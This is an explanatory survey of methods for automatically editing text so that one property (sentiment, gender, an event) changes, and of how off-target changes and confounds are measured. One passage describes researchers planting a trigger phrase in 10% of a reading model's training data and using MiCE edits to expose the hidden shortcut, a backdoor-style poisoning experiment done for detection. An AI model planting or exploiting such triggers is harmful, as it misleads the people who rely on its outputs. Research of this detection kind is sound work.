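# Automatic counterfactual text editing and how to check that only the target property changed

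## What is a counterfactual edit, and what should it leave unchanged?

A counterfactual edit is a rewritten version of a text that should differ from the original in only one chosen property, such as its sentiment, the gender of a person in it, or whether it is true. Researchers use these edits to train and test language models (neural networks that learn to predict text) and to estimate which features of a text a model responds to. But almost any rewrite changes more than one property, so someone who compares two texts to measure the effect of sentiment may actually be measuring the effect of length, tone or topic.

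*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) gives a typical example from film reviews. The original reviewer complains of "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gives the film 3 stars out of 10. In the edited version, the scene is one of the "wildest" and the film gets 8 stars. Sentiment is the *target property*, the one the edit should change. The two versions form a *minimal pair*, meaning two texts that differ in one property and are otherwise as alike as possible. Linguists have long used the term for two words that differ in a single sound and therefore in meaning, such as "pat" and "bat" (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*).

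A person wrote this edit. In automatic editing, a model called the *editor* writes it. A *judge*, which may be a model or a person, decides which value of the target property a text has. The *label-flip rate* is the share of edits that the judge assigns to a different class from the original. *Edit distance* counts the word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, usually divided by the length of the text. The edit to the review substitutes two of fifteen words, so its edit distance is about 0.13. *Perplexity* measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and a clumsy edit tends to raise it.

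An *off-target change* is any difference between the original and the edit that the target property does not require. The word "wildest" is a small example, because it praises the scene for being exciting, which a positive review need not do; "best" would have stayed closer to the original. This hardly matters in a single pair, but if every positive version in a dataset became more excited as well as more favourable, excitement would be a *confound*, an off-target feature that varies with the target across the dataset, so that nobody can tell the two apart. Two procedures correct for off-target changes. In a *double rewrite*, the editor changes its own edit back to the original value of the target property, so that both texts being compared have passed through the editor. A *paraphrase baseline* is an edit of matched size that preserves the meaning, and it measures how much any edit at all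 changes a model's output.

### Why researchers want pairs

Ordinary labelled data contains many confounds. Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the words of about 1,700 film reviews from IMDb. It gave "romantic" one of the highest positive weights and "horror" one of the highest negative weights, though neither word expresses an opinion. The classifier got 80% of ordinary reviews right but only 51% of rewritten ones, about the rate expected from guessing. In another test, they deleted every span that a human reviser had changed from the training reviews and trained models on the rest. Three of the five kinds of model still scored between 58% and 60% on intact reviews, although the remaining training text was by construction compatible with either verdict.

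Pairing each review with its rewrite removes this kind of signal because the same word appears under both labels. If the data contains a negative review of a horror film and a version rewritten to be positive, the word "horror" no longer predicts the label. After training on originals and rewrites together, the linear classifier scored 84% on originals and 87% on rewrites, and the genre words lost their influence. Training on the same number of ordinary reviews would have given a slightly higher score on originals, 85%.

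Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, prove that a linear model trained on original texts and ideal edits of them ignores spurious features. They write a text as a vector with two parts, *x*ᵣ for the features that determine the label and *x*ₛ for the spurious ones, and code the label *y* as +1 or −1. An edit adds a vector *z* to the text and turns *y* into −*y*. In the ideal case, *z* moves *x*ᵣ to the average of the opposite class and leaves *x*ₛ unchanged, so each value of *x*ₛ occurs equally often with both labels. The covariance of *x*ₛ with the label is *μ*ₛ among the originals and −*μ*ₛ among the edits, which cancel in the combined data. Its covariance with *x*ᵣ cancels in the same way, so least-squares regression gives the spurious features a weight of exactly zero. The method is attractive because nobody has to name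 the spurious features in advance, but it depends entirely on the assumption that the edit leaves them unchanged.

The same reasoning applies to a neural network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from these activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and checks which side of a threshold the sum falls on. The weights define the direction onto which the probe projects the activations. To train a probe on pairs of originals and edits, a researcher runs both texts through the model and fits the weights so that originals and edits fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A cruder method subtracts the original's activations from the edit's, averages these differences over all pairs and uses the average as the direction. Subtraction removes what the two texts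 share but keeps the effects of every off-target change, so the probe may learn those too.

### Pairs written by hand

People wrote the first large collections of counterfactual edits. Kaushik and colleagues hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each of 2,500 reviews to two of them. The workers had to revise the text so that the opposite label applied, keep it coherent, and make no unnecessary changes. Other workers revised sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Revising a review took about five minutes, and revising a sentence took about four. The whole study cost $10,778.

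The workers' edits fell into eight common patterns. Some, such as replacing a modifier or changing the star rating, change little besides the sentiment. Others change more. One worker turned praise into complaint by putting "deep" and "realistic" into scare quotes and adding "(who are they kidding?)". Another inserted a remark that there was no reason to keep watching past ten minutes. Both edits flip the sentiment, but they also make the negative version longer and more sarcastic than the positive one. The workers also disagreed about where to edit. The overlap between the positions that two people changed in the same review was 42% for the shortest reviews and 16% for the longest, so a review has no single minimal edit that a careful person would find.

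Gardner and colleagues preferred to have experts make the edits. For their *contrast sets*, researchers who knew a dataset well, usually its authors, made small changes to its test examples so that the correct answer changed. The edits had to be small to preserve any accidental regularities in the original wording. The researchers didn't use a model while editing, because seeing its outputs would steer the edits towards that model's quirks. Most examples took one to three minutes, though sentences for grammatical parsing took fifteen. Across ten datasets, models did worse on the edited examples. A sentiment classifier fell from 94% to 84%, and a reading-comprehension model fell from 80 to 54 points. The models did worse because the edits removed cues they relied on. The edited film reviews were no harder to judge, since people scored about the same on them as on the originals.

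People who edit by hand, however, tend to overlook some kinds of edit. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) observe in *Polyjuice* that somebody who wants to reverse "It is great for kids" will think of "not great" and may never think of "great for no one". Joshi and He measured how such gaps affect a model by sorting the hand-written inference edits by type and training on one type at a time. After training on edits that only insert words, the model correctly classified 79% of other insertions but 55% of edits that add or remove a negation. A model trained on the same number of ordinary, unedited examples correctly classified 69% of the negation edits. The insertion edits had taught the model to disregard negation, which does matter, because the people who wrote them had left it unchanged.

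The workers' edits also strengthened an existing confound. In the original inference data, a disproportionate share of sentences containing "no" or "not" were contradictions, and the edits increased that share, presumably because negation is the quickest way to contradict something. On a standard test that pairs negation words with other answers, accuracy was 50% after training on the edits, compared with 58% after training on ordinary data. Human edits also leave more general traces. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT, a widely used language model, could tell rewritten reviews from original ones 77% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. This did limited harm in their data because half the rewrites were positive and half negative. But if someone starts with only negative reviews and makes them all positive, the traces of editing coincide with the target property.

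### Flipping a prediction is a different task from flipping a label

In this literature, "counterfactual" can mean an edit that changes a model's prediction or one that changes the text's true label. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) defines a counterfactual of a text *x*, for a particular model *f*, as the closest text *c* for which *f*(*c*) is the desired class. The survey nevertheless lists the hand-written reviews as its first family of methods, although the people who wrote them worked without a model and changed what the text actually said. According to a footnote in *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), an edit that explains a model must flip the model's prediction, while an edit that serves as training data must flip the ground-truth label.

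An edit can change either a model's prediction or the text's true label without changing the other. For the linear classifier that treats "horror" as a bad sign, replacing "horror" with "romantic" in a mildly negative review could well flip the prediction, though the review would be as negative as before. That flip would be useful for understanding the classifier, but the edited review would be a mislabeled training example if it were labeled "positive". *Polyjuice* reports the opposite case, in which a sentiment model still predicted "positive" after "great for kids" was changed to "great for no one". A search for prediction flips would discard that edit, even though it is the kind that a training set lacks.

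A probe for sentiment needs pairs of texts whose true labels differ. If the labels come from a classifier's predictions, the probe learns the features the classifier uses to predict sentiment, including genre words. The label-flip rate measures how often a judge gives the edit a different label from the original, so it can't show by itself whether the true labels differ. If the judge is the model under study, the rate counts changes in that model's predictions. It approximates the rate of true flips only to the extent that the judge labels the texts correctly.

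### What "everything else the same" can mean

The instruction to avoid unnecessary changes doesn't specify which changes are necessary. Changing the doctor's gender in "the doctor ran because he is late" clearly requires changing the pronoun, or the sentence appears to be about two people. Kaushik and colleagues recount that an early word-swapping program exchanged gendered words but left first names unchanged, even where a name and a pronoun referred to the same person, and that later work added pairs of names. Languages with grammatical gender require more changes. In Spanish, changing the gender of "el médico cansado" (the tired doctor) gives "la médica cansada", which changes all three words, so a limit on edit distance that suits English would reject the edit.

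Mere correlates, at the other extreme, are features that often accompany the target's new value but that nothing in the text requires. Negative reviews may be longer than positive ones, but a particular review does not have to get longer when its verdict becomes negative. An editor that lengthens it has made it more like a typical negative review, when the task was to produce this review with a negative verdict.

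It is harder to decide whether causal consequences belong to the edit or should stay unchanged. A separate line of research on them began with *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (Qin, Bosselut and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the task of counterfactual story rewriting. Each story has five sentences. One worker replaces the second with something contrary to it, chosen so that at least one later sentence no longer fits, and another repairs the ending with as few edits as possible. In one story, Pierre dresses up as a vampire for Halloween and gets a black cape. If he decides to be a werewolf instead, the cape becomes a brown sweater, but his love of Halloween stays. The dataset holds 29,849 such rewrites. *DTO* (2026) trains models for the same task and keeps the division into premise, event and ending.

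Models from 2019 failed in two ways when revising a story's ending to fit a new second sentence. In one story, Rob trips over another player in a football match, and the new second sentence has him take up the guitar instead. A model without special training changed too much, dropping the old ending and inventing a touring band. A model trained on human rewrites kept the old ending and swapped the nouns, so that Rob tripped over the guitar "during the song", an event that doesn't follow from the new sentence.

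Chen, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Editing for Counterfactual Stories*, tried to compute which words have to change. For every word of the old ending, their method divides its probability under the original event by its probability under the new one. A high ratio marks the word as a likely conflict and gives it priority for editing. If Kelly never beats her Mario game, "happy" conflicts with the new event, but the sentence about playing through the levels can stay. Because a language model's probabilities reflect what tends to occur together, a word that only co-occurs with the old event can score as high as one that the event brought about. The researchers partly concede this weakness when they assume that there are no hidden common causes.

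*CoBe*, a newer benchmark by Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, addresses that confusion. It contains 2,377 short scenarios, each with a request of the form "rewrite this as it would have gone if …". A valid edit must take the facts as given, change the one event and whatever depends on it, and leave everything else unchanged, including background conditions. *CoBe* contrasts this with looking up what usually accompanies the altered event. An old example illustrates the difference between intervening on an event and inferring from its absence. Intervening gives "Had Oswald not shot Kennedy, and had nobody else, Kennedy would have lived." Inferring gives "If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, somebody else did," since Kennedy is dead.

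In one scenario, a surgeon sees a fracture on a scan and schedules an operation, and the model is asked to make him recommend physiotherapy instead. A correct edit keeps the fracture and has the hospital staff react with bafflement. Claude Opus 4.7 removed the fracture, which made the edit invalid because physiotherapy was now a sensible recommendation. In another scenario, a professor has noticed that nights are clear whenever he plays classical music on the drive to the observatory. Asked to add the music on a cloudy night, Gemini 3.1 Pro also cleared the sky. Three flagship models of spring 2026 satisfied all criteria in 54% of cases on average, and they more often changed things that were not downstream of the edit than failed to change things that were. Claude Opus 4.7 also served as the judge, and its judgments were checked against those of three human experts. Changing too much is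 the worse fault for a user who wants pairs of original and edited texts, because a probe trained on the surgeon's two versions could learn to detect the fracture instead of the recommendation.

Raghavan and colleagues say that the consequences of an edit should follow, and the case for their view is strong where the target is an event. If rain cancels football practice and the edit changes the sport to badminton, a text that still has practice cancelled because "the court was too wet" reads like a mistake. The original doesn't, so the pair now has an off-target difference, and holding everything else fixed is impossible here. The case against their view is that each consequence is another difference between the two texts. If practice goes ahead in every badminton version, a probe for the sport can succeed by detecting whether practice took place. In causal inference, letting consequences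 follow gives the *total effect* of the change, and holding them fixed gives the *direct effect*.

For probes, the stricter reading is the better default, except that a consequence may change when leaving it would make the text contradict itself or put its label in doubt. Choosing texts that end before any consequences appear often avoids the problem. Where that fails, the consequences should at least vary from pair to pair, so that no single one always accompanies the target. Other purposes can justify looser rules, as Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals*. In some settings, their larger, more natural rewrites trained sentiment classifiers better than hand-made minimal edits did. Such variety helps a classifier handle new text, but it is much less useful for finding out which difference a model responded to.

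### A specification for one edit

It is best to write the rule down before the editor starts, whatever the rule is. Suppose the review of the sports film had two more sentences between the complaint and the rating: "My brother chose it. We left before the end." A specification for making the review positive could then read as follows.

| Part of the text | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "worst" | Change to an opposite of equal strength: "best", not "wildest" | Carries the target property |
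| "3 stars" | Change to 8 | Would contradict the praise; 8 lies as far above the middle of a ten-point scale as 3 lies below it |
| "We left before the end" | May change, in the same number of words | A consequence of the verdict; leaving it would make the review mixed |
| Sports film, brother, who chose it | Keep | Topic and background |
| Number and order of sentences, word count | Keep | Correlates of sentiment at most |
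| Plain tone | Keep: no sarcasm, exclamation marks or new reasons for the verdict | Correlates of sentiment at most |

An edit that replaces "worst" with "best", "3" with "8" and "left before" with "stayed to" meets every requirement. It substitutes four of the 24 words, which gives an edit distance of about 0.17.

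## How do models trained for perturbation produce an edit?

To use an automatic editor, someone must first turn a specification like this one into an input the model can use. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers mostly started from a pretrained language model and *fine-tuned* it, or trained it further on examples of the task. Later work built on three designs from 2020 and 2021, which differ in what the user supplies. Polyjuice takes the name of a kind of change, such as negation. MiCE takes the label that a classifier should assign to the edited text, and Tailor takes a list of who did what to whom, where and when. Many users would now prompt a general language model instead, but off-target changes are easier to trace in the older systems because choosing where to edit and choosing the new words are separate steps.

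### Polyjuice: naming the kind of change

Polyjuice is a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which generates text from left to right, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To train it to edit, Wu and colleagues collected 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. Some pairs came from hand-written counterfactuals and contrast sets, and others from collections of paraphrases or of sentences with swapped words. The rest were sentences in ordinary datasets that happened to resemble each other.

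Each pair becomes one string with four parts: the original sentence, a *control code* that names the kind of change, the new sentence with blanks, and the words that fill the blanks. For the original "It is great for kids" and the code for negation, the third part could be "It is ___ great for ___" and the fourth "not" and "children". Filling the blanks gives "It is not great for children."

GPT-2 continues whatever text it receives, so a user can supply the first one, two or three parts, and the model writes the rest. If the user supplies only the sentence, the model determines both the kind of change and its place. The user can fix the kind of change by adding a code, and then its place by adding blanks. To train the model to handle blanks of any size, the researchers wrote out each pair several times, with blanks that ranged from the changed words alone to the entire sentence. This produced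 657,144 training prompts, about 3.5 per pair.

There are eight codes:

| Code | What changes | "A dog is embraced by the woman" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| negation | A negation appears or disappears | A dog is not embraced by the woman |
| quantifier | The number or amount | Three dogs are embraced by the woman |
| shuffle | Phrases trade places | A woman is embraced by the dog |
| lexical | One word or noun phrase | A dog is attacked by the woman |
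| resemantic | A short phrase, with the remaining grammar intact | A dog is wrapped in a blanket |
| insert | A short phrase appears | A dog is embraced by the little woman |
| delete | A short phrase disappears | A dog is embraced |
| restructure | The grammatical structure | A dog is hugging the woman |

A program assigned the codes to the training pairs by comparing the grammar of the two sentences. If a pair contained several changes, the program gave it the code for the change that altered the meaning most. The pair about kids therefore counts as negation, although "kids" also became "children". Polyjuice learned to negate partly from pairs like this, and such pairs are poor training for an editor that should change only one property.

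The model also follows the codes unreliably. Wu and colleagues gave it 300 prompts per code and counted a success if at least one of its three best outputs contained the requested change. For negation, the success rate was 47%, compared with 5% for a version trained without codes. For quantifiers, it was 56%, compared with 50%. Some failures occurred because the requested change couldn't be made by filling in the blank. For example, no final word can negate "a dog is embraced by a ___". In other cases, the model favored one edit regardless of the code, such as changing the number in "two dogs are running".

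Some combinations of code and blanks lead to nonsense, so a filter compares each edit with its original. Ordinary GPT-2 assigns a log-probability to both, and the filter drops the edit if the value for the sentence or for the changed part falls by more than 10 points. This limit is loose, since a fall of 10 points in natural logarithms means that the edit is about 22,000 times less probable than the original. Crowd workers judged that 78% of edits to sentences from film reviews, 76% of edits to questions and 86% of edits to inference sentences were "likely written by native speakers".

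A control code specifies the kind of edit but not the resulting label. When Wu and colleagues had crowd workers label Polyjuice edits for contrast sets, between 40% and 63% of the edits, depending on the task, kept the original label. "It is great for adults" and "It is scary for kids" each change one word of "It is great for kids", but only the second reverses the sentiment. The researchers discarded the edits that kept their label. This was practical because a worker needed a median of only 10 seconds to label an inference edit, far less than it takes to write one by hand. The remaining edits were about as hard for models as contrast sets written by experts. Accuracy fell from 94% to 85% on sentiment and from 92% to 72% on inference.

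Two other tendencies of Polyjuice matter more for minimal pairs. Wu and colleagues noticed that in some contexts it produces negative words slightly more often than positive ones. If someone used it to change the number of people in a text, the edits might on average be more negative than the originals, and a probe for number could then learn to detect negative tone. Polyjuice also tends to shorten inputs that are longer than the sentences in its training data. *CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) compared editors on whole film reviews and found that Polyjuice's edits averaged 95 tokens and the originals 184, so length alone would distinguish many of the edits from their originals.

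### MiCE: searching for a new prediction

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) introduces MiCE, which explains why a classifier predicted one label and not another by finding a small, fluent edit that produces the other label. The system consists of the classifier under study and an editor. The editor is T5, a Google model originally trained largely to fill gaps in text.

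In the first stage, the editor learns which words go with which label. For each training text, MiCE computes the gradient of the classifier's score for the label with respect to every token. The gradient measures how much the score would change if the numbers representing the token changed slightly, so the tokens with the largest gradients are roughly those that most affect the prediction. MiCE hides the 20% to 55% of tokens with the largest gradients and puts the label in front of the remaining text. T5 is then trained to restore the missing words, and it learns to use the label because the label helps predict them.

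In the second stage, MiCE hides the most influential words in a text and puts a different label in front of the rest, and the editor fills the gaps. One test text is a newsgroup message from somebody who is planning a weekend in Chicago to see a first Cubs baseball game and asks where to stay and eat. The classifier assigns it to "rec", the recreation groups. When MiCE uses the label "soc" (society), the edited message looks forward to a first "Christian immersion" instead, and the classifier predicts "soc". The weekend in Chicago and the request for advice are still there.

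MiCE uses binary search to set how much of the text to hide, between 0% and 55%. It starts with the middle of that range and samples 15 ways of filling the gaps. If any of them changes the prediction, MiCE tries a smaller share next; otherwise it tries a larger one. Four such steps narrow the range to about 3.5 percentage points. If a round fails, MiCE keeps the three edits that came closest to the target label and continues from each of them (*beam search*), for at most three rounds. A full round from three edits tests 3 × 4 × 15 = 180 candidates. Editing an average film review took about 15 seconds.

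Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on sentiment in IMDB film reviews, topics in newsgroup messages and multiple-choice reading questions from RACE. They also trained editors on texts with random words hidden instead of influential ones. They measured edit size as the edit distance divided by the length of the original.

| Dataset | Flip rate | Edit size | Flip rate, random masking | Edit size, random masking |
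|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 1.000 | 0.173 | 1.000 | 0.257 |
| Newsgroups | 0.992 | 0.261 | 0.968 | 0.378 |
| RACE | 0.915 | 0.331 | 0.799 | 0.440 |

Random masking made the edits a third to a half larger but barely lowered the flip rate except on RACE. Withholding labels in both stages had a similar effect on IMDB, where the flip rate fell only to 0.994 but the edit size more than doubled to 0.369. An editor without any fine-tuning still reached a flip rate of 0.995, with an edit size of 0.360. The search can therefore flip nearly every sentiment prediction without a fine-tuned editor, and training mainly reduces how much text it has to change. Since the same classifier guides the search and determines whether a prediction has flipped, a flip rate of 1.000 is no evidence that the reviews' sentiment changed.

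### Why the search exploits a classifier's quirks

A search for the smallest edit that flips a classifier's prediction favours the features the classifier weighs most heavily, which may not carry the text's meaning. Suppose a classifier gives a review a score of +3 and labels every score above zero positive. Replacing a word of praise with a word of blame lowers the score by 1, and replacing a high star rating with a low one lowers it by 4. An editor would have to replace three words of praise to flip the prediction, but only one rating, so the search returns a review full of praise with a low rating at the end.

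In one review, MiCE replaced "7/10" with "4/10". The classifier switched to "negative", although the praise for the acting and the characters remained. Ross and colleagues examined the 902 IMDB edits that changed at most 5% of the text. For each word, they compared how often MiCE removed it with how often it occurred in the reviews. When the target was a negative prediction, the three words MiCE removed most often relative to their frequency were "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10".

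They also planted a quirk to see whether MiCE would find it. In 10% of the training examples for a reading-comprehension model, they put the phrase "It is interesting to note that" in front of a sentence containing the correct answer. The model scored 84% on the test, the same as a model trained without the planted phrase, so the problem could not be detected from accuracy. But 17.2% of the MiCE edits for this model contained the phrase. In one passage, all four of a man's children go to the same university. MiCE inserted the phrase followed by a claim that three of them got good marks there, and the model's answer to how many had gone changed from "all" to "three", even though the passage still stated that all of them went.

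Such edits help with debugging a classifier, but a sentiment probe trained on them could learn to detect star ratings. Ross and colleagues warn that naively training on MiCE edits could strengthen the biases those edits expose. A small edit size also doesn't show that an edit resembles a human one. On 76 film reviews that experts had also edited, the average edit sizes were close, 0.179 for MiCE and 0.149 for the experts, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that the experts changed.

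### Tailor: rewriting the roles in a sentence

Tailor gives the user control over how a sentence is edited, whereas MiCE lets the user choose only the outcome. Tailor describes a sentence by its *semantic roles*, the parts that its phrases play in an event, such as the agent who acts, the patient who is acted on, the place and the time. Ross, Wu and colleagues (2021) built control codes from these roles and fine-tuned T5 to write sentences that match them.

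Tailor's example is "In the operation room, the doctor comforted the athlete." A parser identifies the verb "comfort" (active, past tense), the agent "the doctor", the patient "the athlete" and the place "in the operation room". Tailor then writes a header listing the roles that may change, followed by a version of the sentence with blanks. Each role in the header has a keyword and a setting for how strictly the model must follow that keyword. "Complete" means that the phrase must be exactly these words, "partial" that it must contain them, and "sparse" that anything suited to the role will do.

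The user then edits the header. In the example, one operation changes the place to a time and keeps only the word "in". Another changes the verb from past to present, and a third loosens the setting for the patient role, which lets T5 add a description of the athlete. "The doctor" stays as ordinary text outside the blanks. T5 fills the blanks and returns "In the midst of the earthquake, the doctor is comforting the athlete panicking."

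The operations can be combined because each one changes its own entry in the header, and the model writes the sentence once, after all the changes. The combination needs no training pairs of its own. Other operations make a sentence passive, move or delete a phrase, swap the agent and the patient, or fill a role with words from another text. Ross and colleagues used two of them to build a test for grammatical parsers. In "It has a diverse range of food at all prices and styles", the phrase "at all prices and styles" describes the food. They deleted it from the patient and requested a new phrase of place beginning with "at". Tailor wrote "It has a diverse range of food at every turn", where "at every turn" modifies the verb.

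Loose settings can cause changes the user didn't request. In the earthquake example, the user asked for a time, but the model also added a disaster and a panicking athlete, because it has to invent content wherever the header leaves it open. Someone who wants pairs that differ only in tense should therefore put only the verb in the header and leave every other phrase as fixed text.

Ordinary fine-tuning would have made the model favor typical sentences too strongly. If the header specifies an athlete who comforts a doctor in an operating room, such a model may still write that the doctor comforted the athlete, because that sentence is likelier. Ross and colleagues countered this with *unlikelihood training*. They used 223,000 examples in which the header matched the sentence and 541,000 in which it contradicted the sentence, and trained the model to give the contradicted sentences a low probability.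 On 1,000 test sentences with randomly altered headers, phrases had the requested role 70.5% of the time, compared with 60.3% without this training. For the requested words, the figures were 64.5% and 45.1%. Some of the random headers were impossible to satisfy, so well-chosen operations should do better.

The evaluation also counted off-target changes directly, since the altered header determines which phrases should change. Weighted by length, about a third of the phrases that changed should have stayed the same. For contrast sets, two of the researchers checked 100 examples per task for an edit that changed the correct answer and needed at most minor fixes. They found one for 82% of yes/no questions after a single attempt, and for 65% of parsing examples after up to ten attempts. Tailor suits properties that the roles express, such as tense, voice or who did what to whom. It has no code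 for sentiment or truthfulness, so a user who wants to reverse a verdict must first decide which phrase to negate or replace.

### Two alternatives to MiCE's search

Like MiCE, CREST and GYC edit a text toward a target label, but neither searches over masking percentages. CREST trains a second model to classify a text from a limited share of its words. CREST then masks the words this model selects, and a T5 editor fills the gaps to fit the opposite label. GYC, which Madaan, Padhi and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Generate Your Counterfactuals*, has no trained editor. It keeps GPT-2's weights fixed and adjusts the hidden states, the numbers the model carries forward from earlier words as it writes. The first adjustment makes GPT-2 reproduce the input, and the second raises a classifier's score for the target label. For example, GYC changes "I am very disappointed with the service" to "I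 am very pleased with the service."

Treviso and colleagues scored the editors on film reviews with a classifier that wasn't used to produce the edits. It assigned the new label to 72% of the edits from MiCE with its binary search. Their version of MiCE used a smaller editor and searched against a different classifier, so the gap between 72% and the original flip rate of 100% can't all be due to MiCE exploiting its classifier's quirks. CREST reached 76% when it hid 30% of the words and 93% when it hid half. Hand-written edits also reached 93%, but with an edit size of 0.14, compared with 0.66 for CREST at the same rate. In a small study where MiCE and CREST both hid half the words, two readers rated how clearly each edited review expressed the new label on a five-point scale. The average rating was 4.1 for CREST, 2.8 for MiCE and 4.6 for hand-written edits.

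Madaan and colleagues also tested GYC with a separate classifier. It assigned a new label to 70% of edits to restaurant and business reviews of at most 15 words, and to 43% of edits to news items. These figures can't be used to rank GYC against CREST because the two were tested on different texts.

Both systems make changes that a change of sentiment doesn't require. CREST replaced one film reviewer's "it's terrible. It is pure trash" with a statement that the film was worth seeing and "very funny", which changed the kind of film as well as the verdict. It also kept the reviewer's remark about still being "screwed up" by the film 17 years later. GYC turned a complaint about burnt pizza into praise for burnt coffee.

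### Editing the representation and decoding it into words

All the methods so far produce a text, which a researcher can then run through a model to see how its activations differ. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, went the other way. They changed the representation first and then generated a text to match it. If *s* is the original text, enc(*s*) the vector that a neural network computes for it and *f* the change to the vector, the edit is

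*s*′ = enc⁻¹(*f*(enc(*s*))).

The researchers applied this to short biographies from the web, with gender as the target property. The encoder turns each biography into a single vector. Their main choice for *f*, a method called MiMiC, shifts and rescales the vectors of men's biographies so that their average and covariance match those of women's biographies, or the reverse. It moves each vector as little as this allows.

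The encoder has no exact inverse, so a trained decoder approximates enc⁻¹ by repeated correction. It writes a first guess, encodes it, compares the result with the target vector and revises the text to reduce the difference. Avitan and colleagues used 20 corrections.

One input describes Barry Wax, a Florida lawyer who was selected to the "Super Lawyers" list for 2017–2018 and handles "a variety of different issues". After the shift from male to female, the decoder produced text about a "Ms. Wax", who was selected by "her peers" in 2016 and practises employment, real estate, bankruptcy and family law. With a stronger shift, the lawyer worked in "all areas of family law", including child custody.

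The target changed in most cases. Human raters identified 10% of a sample of men's biographies as being about women before the edit and 86% afterwards. For women's biographies, the share identified as being about men rose from 3% to 82%.

But the words for gender were not the only ones to move. To find the others, the researchers compared the edited biographies with biographies that had gone through the encoder and decoder without any shift. For each word *w*, they computed

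log [ *p*(*w* | shifted) / *p*(*w* | unshifted) ],

which is positive if the shift made the word more frequent. From male to female, "ms" and "she's" rose, as did "maternal", "domestic" and "newborn", while "enterprise", "prof" and "hardware" fell. From female to male, "developer" and "managers" rose and "caring" and "classrooms" fell. A single pair can show the same thing. When the decoder received the unaltered vector of a Dr. Ahn, it wrote that he was certified by the American Board of Pediatrics. From the shifted vector, it wrote that she was certified by an academy of nurse practitioners.

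Such changes occur because the shift is estimated from group averages. Suppose that 40% of the women's biographies in a dataset and 10% of the men's were about nurses, and that gender and profession each add a component to the vector. The average for women would then differ from the average for men by the gender component plus 0.3 times the nursing component, and a method that matches the averages has to add both. The word lists are therefore evidence that the representation contains professions and interests that correlate with gender in these biographies, and that a shift based on averages changes them too. They don't show that the encoder can't represent gender separately from profession.

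Even without a shift, the decoder alters numbers and place names, paraphrases freely, and makes the text more predictable. Average perplexity under the language model Mistral 7B was 22.6 for the original biographies and 18.2 for the decoded ones, and the shifts changed it by at most one more point. A classifier that predicts professions scored 86.4% when trained on the originals and 81.5% when trained on unshifted reconstructions, which suggests that the reconstructions lost some content. If an original biography is paired with a decoded edit, the two will therefore differ in predictability and detail for reasons unrelated to gender. Pairing the edit with the unshifted reconstruction is better because both texts have passed through the decoder.

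That comparison can't remove everything, because the decoder may behave differently when a vector has been altered. Avitan and colleagues also tried LEACE, which erases the information about gender that a linear classifier could use. Raters then judged 66% of the originally female biographies and 64% of the originally male ones to be about men. With little information about gender left in the vector, the decoder seems to have defaulted to writing about a man roughly two-thirds of the time. It may also add professions by default. The researchers had fine-tuned it on the same collection of biographies, so when a shifted vector indicates a woman, it could add nursing because the women in its training data were often nurses, even if the vector contains nothing about nursing. That association doesn't affect the unshifted reconstruction of a man's biography, so subtracting the reconstruction's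 word frequencies doesn't remove the association's effects.

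## How well do general language models edit text on instruction?

A general language model can edit text without control codes, role headers or special training. The user describes the change in ordinary words, and the model returns the new text. This works even for properties such as truthfulness, for which Tailor has no code. But the user loses control over where the edit happens. MiCE and Tailor only fill blanks, so the words outside the blanks stay the same. A general model rewrites the whole text and can change any word, for example by correcting a typo. Researchers have added steps to the prompt to regain some control.

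### Naming the decisive words first

*Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) compares two procedures, both called FIZLE. The simpler one gives the model the text, its current label and the target label in a single prompt, and asks for minimal changes. The guided one first asks the model to list the words responsible for the current label, then uses a second prompt to ask it to change only a minimal set of those words.

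*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) gives an output for each kind of prompt, with "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." as the original text.

| | One instruction | Words first |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, condensed | This paragraph got the label "negative". Change as little as you can so that the classifier would call it "positive". | (1) List the words that caused the label "negative". (2) Change as few of these words as you can, and no others, so that the label becomes "positive". |
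| Words listed | none | dull, predictable, failed, engage |
| Edited text | The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising. | The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience. |

The single instruction produced an edit distance of 7/11 (0.64) and removed the mention of the audience. Listing the words first reduced the distance to 3/11 (0.27). The second edit still isn't ideal, because "enjoyable" is not the opposite of "predictable" and "engaging" duplicates the final clause.

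Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried both versions on IMDB film reviews. The flip rates count changes in the predictions of DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT that they had fine-tuned on such reviews. They divided the number of edits by the length of the longer text, so the distances are only roughly comparable with those for MiCE.

| Model | Flip rate, one instruction | Edit distance | Flip rate, words first | Edit distance |
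|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59.2% | 0.24 | 78.5% | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 99.6% | 0.23 | 97.2% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 0.56 | 93.6% | 0.39 |

Listing the words first made the edits smaller for all three models. GPT-4o, the newest model, flipped as many predictions as GPT-4 but changed more than twice as much of the text. On news articles, where the task was to change the topic, listing the words first reduced GPT-4o's flip rate from 90% to 63%, presumably because a few words rarely determine what an article is about.

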